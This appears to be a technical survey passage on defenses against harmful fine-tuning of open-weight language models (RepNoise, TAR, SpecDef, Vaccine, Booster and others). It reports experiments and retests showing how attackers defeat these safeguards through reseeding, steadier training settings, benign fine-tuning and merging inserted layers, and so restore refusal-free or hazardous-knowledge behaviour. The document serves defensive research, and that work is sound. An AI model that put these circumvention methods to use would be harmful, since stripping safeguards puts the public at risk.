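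The main experiments used 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public collection covering 14 categories of harm. Each question had a harmful answer and a safe one. The second and third terms skip the tokens that the harmful and safe texts share, mainly the question, so RepNoise does not directly scramble the model's representation of the request. The best settings were α = 1 and β = 0.001. The paper's formula and pseudocode assign these weights to opposite terms, but its later discussion follows the formula, in which β controls ℓ_ascent.

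### Why depth might matter

Rosati and colleagues also trained a model without the noise term. This model differed from an attacked model mainly in its last layers, while the RepNoise model's differences were spread more evenly across layers. They concluded that a defense has to reach deep into the network, and tested this by freezing some layers while applying RepNoise. The table gives harmfulness after an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, for different learning rates and numbers of harmful examples.

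| Layers frozen while applying RepNoise | 3×10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 3×10⁻⁵, 10,000 examples | 6×10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No defense at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

RepNoise failed completely when it could not change the early layers. The results for later layers are harder to explain. Freezing only the last layer gave 0.67 with 10,000 examples, but freezing layers 20–31, which include the last one, gave 0.13. Chance differences between runs may explain some of this difference.

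A toy model suggests how depth could help. Suppose the output on a harmful request is v × w, where w is an early weight and v a later one, and the attacker trains toward an output of 1 by gradient descent on half the squared error. If the defender sets v to 0 and leaves w at 1, the output reaches 0.5 in 6 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. If the defender instead shrinks both weights to 0.01, it takes about 48 steps, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. But raising the learning rate to 1 reduces those 48 steps to 7, so in this model a higher learning rate can cancel the delay that depth adds.

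### The original results

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 BeaverTails examples at learning rates of 3×10⁻⁵, 6×10⁻⁵ and 8×10⁻⁵. A classifier trained on BeaverTails then estimated the probability that each of the model's answers to 300 new questions was harmful. Each cell gives the average probabilities from the lowest learning rate to the highest. Every model in the table scored 0.05 before the attack.

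| Defense | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 / 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.72 / 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.75 / 0.74 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.26 / 0.64 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.75 / 0.77 |
| Security Vectors | 0.07 / 0.23 / 0.52 | 0.08 / 0.37 / 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 / 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.12 |

Only RepNoise held up in all six attacks, even though Security Vectors had the advantage of controlling the attacker's training, which it requires. However, RepNoise always ended slightly above 0.05, the threshold that the group's own guidelines recommend. Without the ascent term, RepNoise failed even against the weakest attack, so both terms seem necessary.

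The defender and attacker used the same examples in these tests, which favors the defender. But harmfulness was still only 0.08 to 0.12 when they used separate halves of the data. It was at most 0.14 when the attack used one of five categories of harm left out of the defense, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model.

The model also met the stability and trainability conditions fairly well. Its scores on seven standard benchmarks changed by at most 0.02, and it learned five harmless tasks as well as the original model did, including turning restaurant descriptions into structured data. But it became more cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous. It fully answered 71% of these, down from 88%, and often partly refused instead.

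### Limits that the original paper reported

Rosati and colleagues defeated RepNoise by training harder. With 10,000 examples, harmfulness rose to 0.74 at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴, about four times the highest rate in the main tests. Two passes over the data at 8×10⁻⁵ also defeated it. The defense also depended heavily on the random seed. At 8×10⁻⁵, it withstood three passes with one seed but failed after one pass with another, so they reported results for a single seed instead of an average.

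The defense generalized poorly beyond the defender's own data. A model defended with BeaverTails scored 0.06 after an attack with 100 BeaverTails examples, but 0.74 after the same attack with 100 questions from another dataset, HEx-PHI. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI questions to the defense reduced the latter score to 0.01. A BeaverTails defense also failed to protect against training on toxic text. After the weakest of those attacks, the defended model was more toxic (0.63) than an undefended one (0.40).

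The paper also claims that RepNoise defends against ordinary fine-tuning and identity shifting, but its results give this little support. On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca raised harmfulness more with RepNoise (from 1.16 to 2.13) than without it (from 1.02 to 1.68). Identity shifting raised harmfulness to 3.4 with RepNoise and 4.2 without it, so RepNoise prevented only part of the damage.

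### The retest

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues tested the defended model that Rosati and colleagues had published. They began with the original code, data, classifier and training settings. That code always presented the examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack with five random seeds.

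The originally reported scores fell within the range of the new ones, so the first results were reproducible. But at learning rates of 6×10⁻⁵ and 8×10⁻⁵, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack. An average over seeds would understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one successful run. If an attack has a 20% chance of success, for instance, five independent attempts have about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

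Qi and colleagues next replaced the original training code with a standard trainer from Hugging Face. They kept the same data and main settings, apart from small differences such as which tokens counted toward the loss. The attack now succeeded more consistently and left the defended model about as vulnerable as the undefended one. The attacker did not need to know how RepNoise works or that it had been applied.

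The study also found similar weaknesses in TAR, a defense that trains against simulated attacks. Its tests of RepNoise mostly used conditions that Rosati and colleagues had claimed the defense could withstand, so the failures go beyond the limits they had already reported.

### What 100 harmless examples show

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the defended model on two datasets with no harmful questions or answers. One had 100 identity-shifting examples, and the other had 100 ordinary Alpaca examples that earlier research had selected as especially likely to weaken refusal. After fine-tuning on either set, the model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions, as measured on three safety benchmarks.

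They argue that if RepNoise had removed the information needed for harmful answers, training on unrelated data could not have brought it back. This is convincing for most of that information. A hundred harmless examples cannot teach a model to answer hundreds of questions about fraud, violence and malware, so most of that ability must have survived in the weights.

The result doesn't show that every harmful fact survived. A model might piece together an answer from general knowledge, and harmfulness scores depend more on compliance than on accuracy. But if harmful answers draw largely on the same knowledge as ordinary ones, that also counts against the idea of removal, because a defender cannot erase that knowledge and still meet the stability condition.

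The original paper contains further evidence that little was removed. Rosati and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether an answer was harmful. An early version of RepNoise with β = 4 lowered the classifiers' accuracy significantly. With β = 0.001, which resisted attacks better, average accuracy across layers fell by only 0.003, a statistically insignificant drop. These classifiers test whether the model distinguishes harmful answers from safe ones, which is easier than writing them.

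The theory also concerns information in activations, which depend on the current weights. In the toy model, setting the early weight to zero would make its activation the same for every input. The later weight would still hold what the model had learned, and training could restore the connection. The 2026 survey by Li and colleagues still classifies RepNoise as a defense that eliminates harmful representations. The evidence better fits a defense that makes them harder to use, at least until further training changes the weights.

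### Spectral deformation

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the original RepNoise team, retested RepNoise and other defenses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They trained each defended model to recover knowledge relevant to biological weapons and counted the steps until it scored above 60% on a multiple-choice test. RepNoise lasted the full run of about 500 steps at the lowest of five learning rates. At the other four it lasted 30 to 40 steps, compared with 10 to 30 for the undefended model. The other existing defenses also failed when the learning rate varied.

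The 2026 paper treats resistance as how much a defender can slow training, and no longer as the removal of information. The slowdown depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If the loss is ½Lθ², with curvature L, one training step at learning rate η changes θ to (1 − ηL)θ. Training diverges if η is greater than 2/L, so high curvature forces the attacker to take tiny steps. If the steps are small enough, the computer's limited numerical precision makes them ineffective.

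Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a large number α and inserts an extra layer after each matrix to cancel the effect. For example, with α = 10,000, a weight of 2 becomes 20,000 and the inserted weight is 0.0001, so their product is still 2. But if training changes the inserted weight by 0.001, the product changes by 20.

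Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five layers of a Llama-3.1-8B model in which another method had already suppressed biological knowledge. With α = 10,000, attempts to restore that knowledge diverged at all five learning rates, usually within about ten steps. They count this as a success because the attacker ends up with a broken model. Scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by about one point at most, even with α = 1 billion.

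Preventing harmful fine-tuning took a larger multiplier. Every run diverged at α = 1,000,000, but smaller values could help the attacker, because larger gradients can speed up learning if they are not large enough to make training diverge. At the lowest learning rate, the undefended model took 293 steps to pass 60% on the harmfulness measure. With α between 1,000 and 10,000, the average score was above 60% after 13 to 33 steps, even though at least one of the three runs in each setting diverged.

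SpecDef also fails the trainability condition, because it blocks harmless training too. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions might target only certain kinds of data. For now, a developer who used SpecDef would give up one of the main benefits of releasing open weights, which is that others can fine-tune the model.

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could undo the change without any training by merging the inserted layers with the matrices they compensate for. They also prove, more generally, that an attacker can reduce the largest singular value in any weight matrix from M to M^(1/k) by splitting each of the n matrices into k layers, which adds at most (k − 1)n layers. With k = 3, a value of 1,000,000 becomes three factors of 100. The maximum number of added layers grows linearly with k, while the protection shrinks much faster.

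In a test on the Llama model with one deformed layer, adding three layers was enough to restore normal learning even when α was a billion. On SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a much smaller model with all its layers deformed, undoing SpecDef took about 4 times as many parameters for α = 100,000 and 10 times as many for α = 10,000,000. In one run, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

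Under the paper's assumptions, the same attack works against any defense that relies on curvature to slow training. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such defenses can prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or computing power, but cannot guarantee security against well-resourced attackers. For such a guarantee, they suggest methods outside training, such as encryption or hardware that verifies what software is running.

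## TAR: training against simulated attackers

RepNoise damages the representations that an attacker is likely to reuse, but its training never includes an attack. A defender can also simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until those attacks fail. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) did this with a very small language model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

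TAR was meant both to make hazardous knowledge hard to recover and to preserve refusal. It seemed to do the first well but did little for the second. Later in 2024, another team reran some of the knowledge-recovery attacks with different random seeds and recovered most of the knowledge.

### Learning where to start

Meta-learning trains a model's weights to do well on a task after some further training, rather than immediately as in ordinary training. A widely used form has two nested loops. The inner loop copies the current weights and trains the copy on a task for a few steps. The outer loop measures how well the trained copy does, adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will do better, and discards the copy. Repeating this many times makes the original weights a good starting point for further training.

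A defender wants the reverse for harmful tasks. Let attack(θ) be the weights after an attacker fine-tunes θ, and let L be a loss that is low when a model is safe. Minimizing L(θ) gives a model that is safe on release, while minimizing L(attack(θ)) gives one that is still safe after the attack.

The hard part is finding out how a change in θ would affect the attacked model. Suppose a model has a single weight, and the attacker moves it toward 1 by gradient descent on ½(θ − 1)² with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so after K steps

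attack(θ) = 1 − 0.9ᴷ(1 − θ)

and the gradient that the defender needs is

L′(attack(θ)) × 0.9ᴷ

After 64 steps, 0.9ᴷ is about 0.001. The defender can hardly affect where this attacker ends up, because the attacker's loss has one valley and every starting point leads to it. A real network's loss has many valleys, and the defender hopes to find a starting point that leads the attacker to a useless one.

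In a model with billions of weights, calculating the equivalent of 0.9ᴷ requires tracking derivatives through every inner step. The usual shortcut, called a first-order gradient, replaces this factor with 1, so the defender takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones. In the example, this makes the gradient about 850 times too large but keeps its sign. With many weights, the true factor differs from one direction to another, so the shortcut gradient can also point in the wrong direction.

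### MLAC: blocking one task

Henderson and colleagues wanted to make a released model no more useful for a harmful task than an untrained one. They defined the attacker's gain from using the model, given n training examples, as

gain(n) = best score starting from θ − best score starting from random weights

Both scores come from fine-tuning with the best settings the attacker can find. If the gain is zero or less, the attacker might as well start from scratch.

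Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) simulates up to 16 steps of training on the harmful task. The outer loop raises the trained copy's loss on that task and lowers the original model's loss on a task it should still perform. The outer loop also tunes the simulated attacker's learning rate and final classification layer, so that the defense is trained against a competent attacker.

The test used professional biographies and BERT-tiny, a small model that classifies text. The model had to recognize a person's profession but resist learning to infer their gender. Henderson and colleagues first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even an untrained model learned from ten examples to infer gender with over 90% accuracy.

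On a task with two possible answers, the model with the highest loss is confidently wrong every time, so an attacker can turn it into a perfect classifier by swapping the labels. MLAC avoids rewarding reversed answers by finding the best linear adjustment of the simulated attacker's outputs before scoring them.

After 50,000 rounds of this training, Henderson and colleagues attacked the model for up to 1,000 steps, trying 50 combinations of settings each time. The model learned to infer gender about as slowly as an untrained one, no matter how many examples they used. An older method, which removes gender information from the model's current representations without simulating fine-tuning, made no apparent difference. Simulating the attack therefore seems to have been essential, and simulating 16 steps was enough for the model to resist a much longer attack.

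This was a small demonstration with one pair of tasks. The defender had to know in advance which harmful task to block and have training data for it. Henderson and colleagues left attacks with adapters to future work and noted that an attacker could also reset part of the network, though this would erase some of what the model had learned.

### The TAR algorithm

TAR begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues assigned each token a fixed random vector and trained the model to turn its internal representations of hazardous text into those vectors. For refusal, they used the refusal training that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had. TAR then repeats these steps:

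1. Choose a simulated attacker, copy the model, and fine-tune the copy for K = 64 steps.
2. Measure the copy's tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, on data that the simulated attacker did not train on. This loss is low if the safeguard has survived.
3. Compute the gradient g_TR of this loss at the copy's weights and, using the first-order shortcut, treat it as a gradient for the original weights.
4. Compute the gradient g_retain of a second loss, which protects ordinary abilities, at the original weights.
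5. Update the original weights and discard the copy.

The retain loss in step 4 is

L_retain = L_LM(θ; x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where x is ordinary text, L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and h_θ(x) and h₀(x) are the model's hidden states now and before this training. The update in step 5 is

θ ← θ − η (λ_TR g_TR + λ_retain g_retain)

where η is the learning rate and the two λ values set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability. For hazardous biology, λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1. Reducing λ_TR to 1 raised general knowledge accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also raised average hazardous accuracy after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

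To save time, Tamirisa and colleagues treated points along each 64-step attack as separate, shorter attacks. They measured L_TR at only some of these points, such as every fourth step. Even with one simulated attack per round, the 750 rounds for hazardous knowledge involve 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took eight high-end GPUs. Booster, a related defense, simulates a single step. With TAR, the model resisted real attacks for longer as K, the number of simulated steps, rose from 8 to 64.

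### Different losses for knowledge and refusal

MLAC trains the model to raise the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this for hazardous knowledge, the model learned to make the loss jump in the first few simulated steps, but it was low again later in the attack, so an attacker could get past the defense by continuing to fine-tune. Raising a loss that has no upper limit can also make the defender's training diverge.

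They chose to maximize entropy instead. If p(v) is the probability that the attacked model gives to token v, the entropy is

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely. As an invented example, suppose a hazardous text has four possible next tokens, one of which is correct.

| Model's prediction | Right token | Each wrong token | Attacker's loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
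| Right token likely | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Right token avoided | 0.01 | 0.33 | 4.61 | 1.14 |
| All tokens equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Maximizing the attacker's loss trains the model to avoid the right token, so the model still distinguishes that token from the others, much like MLAC's classifier with swapped labels. Maximizing entropy instead pushes the model to give every token the same probability, which doesn't reveal which one is right. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is log(128,256) ≈ 11.76. With the entropy loss, TAR eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

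Random tokens are an acceptable response to a question about weapons biology, if the only aim is to withhold knowledge. They are a poor substitute for refusal, which has to be a coherent answer. For refusal, TAR therefore uses direct preference optimization, a loss that compares two answers to the same request:

L_TR = −log σ( β [ log(p(r)/p₀(r)) − log(p(c)/p₀(c)) ] )

Here r is a refusal, c is a compliant answer, p gives their probabilities after the simulated attack, p₀ gives their probabilities in the original model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the attacked model favors the refusal more strongly. It is meant to keep refusal more likely than compliance, whereas the entropy loss is meant to stop the attacker from learning.

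### The original tests on hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons, not weapons instructions. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. They measured general knowledge with the MMLU test, leaving out the subjects closest to each hazard.

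The first version of the paper reports up to 28 attackers per subject, most of which trained for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. The attackers differed in their data, learning rate, optimizer and batch size. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method that scrambles the model's representations of hazardous text but does not train against attacks. The scores after attacks are averages over all attackers.

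| Subject | General knowledge, original → TAR | Hazardous, original | Hazardous, TAR before attacks | Hazardous, TAR after attacks | Hazardous, RMU after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3% → 54.9% | 70.5% | 24.0% | 31.3% | 57.7% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% → 57.9% | 47.8% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 44.6% |
| Computer security | 68.2% → 55.8% | 46.4% | 26.3% | 29.5% | 39.9% |

On average, attacks against TAR recovered little hazardous knowledge. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 0.001. Against another unlearning method, the same attack took fewer than 20 steps to reduce the loss to a level where hazardous knowledge usually returns.

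Two of the 28 attackers trained LoRA adapters instead of all the weights, and TAR did not withstand them. It had trained only against simulated attackers that used full fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues expected this to be easy to fix because they had already fixed a similar weakness. An earlier version of TAR failed against attackers who trained on ordinary and hazardous text in separate stages. After they added a short attack of this type to the simulations, hazardous accuracy after the real attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%.

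That repair is good evidence that TAR can train a model to resist a particular attack. It also suggests that the model may remain vulnerable to attacks nobody has simulated. A developer can patch weaknesses found in testing, but attackers can keep looking for new ones once the weights are public.

Tamirisa and colleagues also tested the two phases of the method separately on biology. These figures come from the revised paper.

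| Training | General knowledge | Hazardous, before attacks | Hazardous, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Nearly all the resistance to fine-tuning came from the simulated attacks. The initial safeguard mostly lowered accuracy before any attack. When a model had been trained against simulated attacks without the initial safeguard, fine-tuning it mostly on hazardous biology lowered its accuracy on that subject from 47.3% to 35.5%. More training on the subject should not have made the model worse if it had merely lacked the knowledge, so the fall suggests that TAR works at least partly by making the model break when someone fine-tunes it.

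In line with this reading, the paper acknowledges as a limitation that when TAR kept accuracy on hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacker is responsible for keeping the model useful. But they warn that an honest user whose data happened to contain restricted material could also end up with a poor model.

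### Results on refusal

To protect refusal, TAR used simulated attackers that trained copies of the model on the less preferred answers from a public collection of conversations. By the end of the 100 rounds, the attacked copies almost always favored refusals over compliant answers throughout the simulated attack. The real attackers fine-tuned the model for ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. Tamirisa and colleagues measured attack success with adversarial prompts from HarmBench, and general conversation quality with MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10.

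| Model | Conversation score before attack | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with representation rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-2-7B with RepNoise | 6.2 | 18.8% | 74.5% |

Representation rerouting defends against adversarial prompts by changing how a model represents harmful requests. The RepNoise result is harder to compare with the others because it comes from an older model.

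TAR lowered attack success after fine-tuning by 8.6 points compared with the undefended model, but the attacks still succeeded almost two thirds of the time. TAR also made the model more than twice as vulnerable to adversarial prompts before fine-tuning. Conversation quality also fell, even though the developers had added 100 steps of ordinary training to improve it.

The gap between the simulated and the real attacks has several possible causes. The real attacks used different data and lasted roughly 170 to 340 steps, compared with 64 in the simulations. The preference loss also measures only whether a given refusal is more probable than a given compliant answer, so a model can score well on this loss and still write a different compliant answer when it responds freely.

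### The retest

Qi and colleagues tested TAR in the same study that broke RepNoise. They tested only the version meant to restrict hazardous knowledge, because the developers' own results showed little benefit for refusal. They used the published biology models and began with three attacks from the TAR paper, running each with five random seeds.

The defended model started at about 25% accuracy, the level of guessing. The original paper reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the other raised accuracy to about 45%. Those scores fell within the range of the new runs, so the original results were reproducible. But for each of the three attacks, the best of the five runs raised accuracy above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. As with RepNoise, an attacker could succeed by repeating an attack that had failed. The attacks generally became more reliable when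 Qi and colleagues switched to a standard training program.

Qi and colleagues also found that in the unsuccessful attacks, the gradients were enormous in the first few steps and the attacker's loss rose sharply. They suspect that the resulting updates were large enough to damage the model. When they used training settings that kept the first updates small, the jump in loss largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly toward zero. The model then consistently regained most of its accuracy on hazardous questions.

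Much of TAR's resistance therefore came from instability in the attacker's fine-tuning, which an attacker can notice and correct. The image-classifier defenses of the 2010s had a similar weakness.

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model only on TAR's retain set, the ordinary text the developers had used to preserve general abilities. This also largely restored accuracy on hazardous biology. They conclude, as they did for RepNoise, that the defense had not removed the knowledge.

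The evidence that the knowledge remained in the weights is somewhat weaker for TAR. Its retain set contained over 42,000 passages related to biology, and the developers used a language model to separate them from the restricted material, so some relevant facts may have stayed in the set. But there were unlikely to be enough of them to teach the model most of an expert-level subject, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

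### What the developers corrected

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training data, and traced their earlier results to a bug. The data loader ignored the random seeds they had set and used a default seed. As a result, their test attacks used only data orders that the simulated attacks had already used during TAR's training.

After fixing this, they found that the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps across different orders, then became unpredictable. The revised paper therefore tests 26 biology attackers for 500 steps each, with three seeds per attacker. Its abstract also replaces "thousands" with "hundreds" in the original claim that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

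The first part of the retest does not refute this narrower claim, because those attacks ran for 1,000 steps. But whether the claim holds still depends on how the attacker trains. TAR remained vulnerable to fine-tuning with adapters, and its developers had not tested the steadier settings that Qi and colleagues used.

A second correction was to the retain set for the first published biology model, which had accidentally included a large amount of the restricted material. Training therefore pushed the model both to forget and to keep some of the same knowledge. Qi and colleagues recovered part of this knowledge without any fine-tuning. When they put the test questions in Llama-3's standard chat format and took the model's answer from its full response, accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45%. The developers cleaned the data and released a second model without this weakness.

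### How an average hides the worst attack

The headline figure for TAR was an average over attackers, most of which were very similar. According to Qi and colleagues, 20 of the 28 biology attackers fine-tuned on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used adapters, so this attack, the most effective one, had little effect on the average.

Suppose 26 similar attacks each leave hazardous accuracy at 29%, and two adapter attacks raise it to 65%. These figures are invented, but their average across the 28 attacks is close to the one Tamirisa and colleagues first reported.

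| Summary of the same defense | Hazardous accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average over all 28 attacks | 31.6% |
| Average after adding 20 more attacks that leave accuracy at 29% | 30.5% |
| Average of the two types of attack, weighted equally | 47.0% |
| Most successful attack | 65.0% |

Adding more failed attacks to the average would make the defense look better without making the model harder to attack. A real attacker can keep whichever model works best, so the most successful attack is a better measure of security. The average would be informative if real attackers chose their settings at random from this list. The same reasoning applies to random seeds, which the revised paper still averages over.

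Qi and colleagues compare a reasonable claim about a defense to the rating of a household safe, which might certify that an expert with common tools will need at least 15 minutes to open the safe. They do not require a defense to withstand every attack. A similar claim for TAR would have to state which training methods and how many steps it covers, and hold for every attack within those limits.

### The cost in ordinary ability

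General knowledge tests understated TAR's effect on the model. Qi and colleagues compared the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both published biology models on a wider range of tasks.

| Test | Original | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
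| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| Harmful answers (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The second model lost about 11 points on MMLU but nearly all its ability to solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so a model can do fairly well by giving the right letter the highest probability. GSM8K requires several sentences of coherent reasoning, and the TAR models often produced nonsense. The Booster paper also reports this collapse.

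Fixing the retain set further degraded TAR models' answers to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues asked 100 such questions, including "What is microbiology?", and measured the perplexity of the answers, which is higher for text that another language model predicts less well. Perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second, which often answered even basic biology questions with garbled text.

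Both TAR models also gave harmful answers more often than the original model. Qi and colleagues suggest that training the models to withhold hazardous knowledge undid some of their refusal training. A developer who used TAR to withhold knowledge of biological weapons could therefore end up with a model more likely to help with fraud.

TAR still allowed some harmless fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained their biology model on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They used a tenth of the learning rate used in many of their attacks, so users who need to change the model more may have less success.

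### Generating attacks with another network

Later methods keep TAR's nested loops but change the simulated attacks. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to generate harmful LoRA adapters, while the defended model learns to resist them.

The design addresses two of TAR's problems. A trained hypernetwork can produce an adapter directly, without dozens of fine-tuning steps, and it supplies the type of attack that TAR's simulations left out. The hypernetwork also keeps adapting as the defense improves, whereas TAR draws its attackers from a fixed list.

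But the change makes the simulated attacks differ from real ones in a new way. Sanyal and colleagues want to stop attackers who can fine-tune all of a model's weights, but a low-rank adapter can represent only some of the updates such an attacker might make. TAR trained against full fine-tuning and failed against adapters. AntiDote has to generalize from adapters to full fine-tuning, and also from generated adapters to those an attacker trains in the ordinary way.

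*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales up the simulated attacks. There is some reason to expect this to help, since longer simulations extended TAR's resistance. But longer simulations alone would not have exposed TAR to adapters or steadier training, so the variety of simulated attacks may matter as much as their length.

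## Vaccine, Booster and four other defenses under longer training

TAR's simulated attacks take dozens of fine-tuning steps each. Vaccine and Booster need much less compute, adding only one or two passes through the model to each step of safety training. In October 2024 and earlier, their developers tested them mainly on fine-tuning sets with at most a few hundred harmful examples. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) trained for longer on thousands of harmful examples and also tested four other defenses: VAA, SAM-unlearning, CTRAP and SDD. Every defended model became more harmful than it had been at release, although one defense kept harmfulness low on one model. They argue that the defenses fail because each relies on limited assumptions about the attacker. The experiment supports their practical warning about these defenses more strongly than this explanation.

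### Vaccine: refusing under the worst small change

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) measured how fine-tuning changes a model's hidden activations on the examples used for its safety training. The activations moved further when the fine-tuning data contained more harmful examples. They call this movement harmful embedding drift and suggest that it makes the model forget its refusals. If a layer computes Wx and fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, the layer's output changes by ΔWx, so later layers receive inputs that the safety training did not prepare them for.

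Vaccine prepares them by disturbing the activations during safety training. Its objective is

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w, ε) ]

where L(w, ε) is the loss on safe answers when a disturbance εₗ is added to the output of each layer l. The limit ρ applies to the disturbances in all layers together. The inner maximization looks for the disturbance that does the most damage, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights w so that the model still gives safe answers.

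Finding the exact worst case would be slow, so Vaccine approximates it with

εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖g‖

where gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's output, and ‖g‖ is the size of the gradients from all layers combined. In a model with two layers whose gradients are 3 and 4, the combined size is 5. With ρ = 2, Vaccine would therefore disturb the layers by 1.2 and 1.6. Each training step needs one pass to find the disturbance and another to train with it, which doubles the training time. The method needs harmful prompts with safe answers but no harmful answers.

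In the main test, Huang and colleagues gave a Llama-2-7B base model safety training, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly movie reviews, with 5% harmful. After fine-tuning, a moderation model judged 52.8% of its answers to new harmful prompts unsafe if it had received ordinary safety training, and 42.8% if it had been trained with Vaccine. Accuracy on the reviews was 94.8% with ordinary safety training and 93.0% with Vaccine. With 2,500 fine-tuning examples, the unsafe shares were 61.4% and 55.4%, so Vaccine's benefit shrank from 10 percentage points to 6.

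Neither model was very safe to begin with. The Vaccine model gave unsafe answers 43.8% of the time before it learned the review task. Vaccine had a 6-point advantage even when the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, so only part of its 10-point advantage reflects resistance to harmful data.

The direction of the disturbance seems to matter. In a test with 10% harmful data, random noise strong enough to reduce the unsafe share to 53.6% also reduced task accuracy to 69.6%. With Vaccine's disturbances, the unsafe share was lower, at 49.0%, and task accuracy was 93.6%.

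### Booster: making one harmful step less effective

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Booster* that training on harmful examples quickly lowered the model's loss on unseen harmful examples, while training on movie reviews did not. They identify steps along the harmful gradient, which they call harmful perturbations, as the cause of lost safety. This explanation mostly restates how harmful fine-tuning works, but it suggests a defense, which is to find weights at which a harmful step has little effect.

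Booster minimizes

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w′) ], where w′ = w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

Here f is the loss on safe answers, h is the loss on harmful answers, and w′ is the weights after one simulated harmful step of length α. The expression in square brackets is how much that step lowers the harmful loss. For a short step, this is approximately α‖∇h(w)‖, so Booster penalizes a steep harmful loss.

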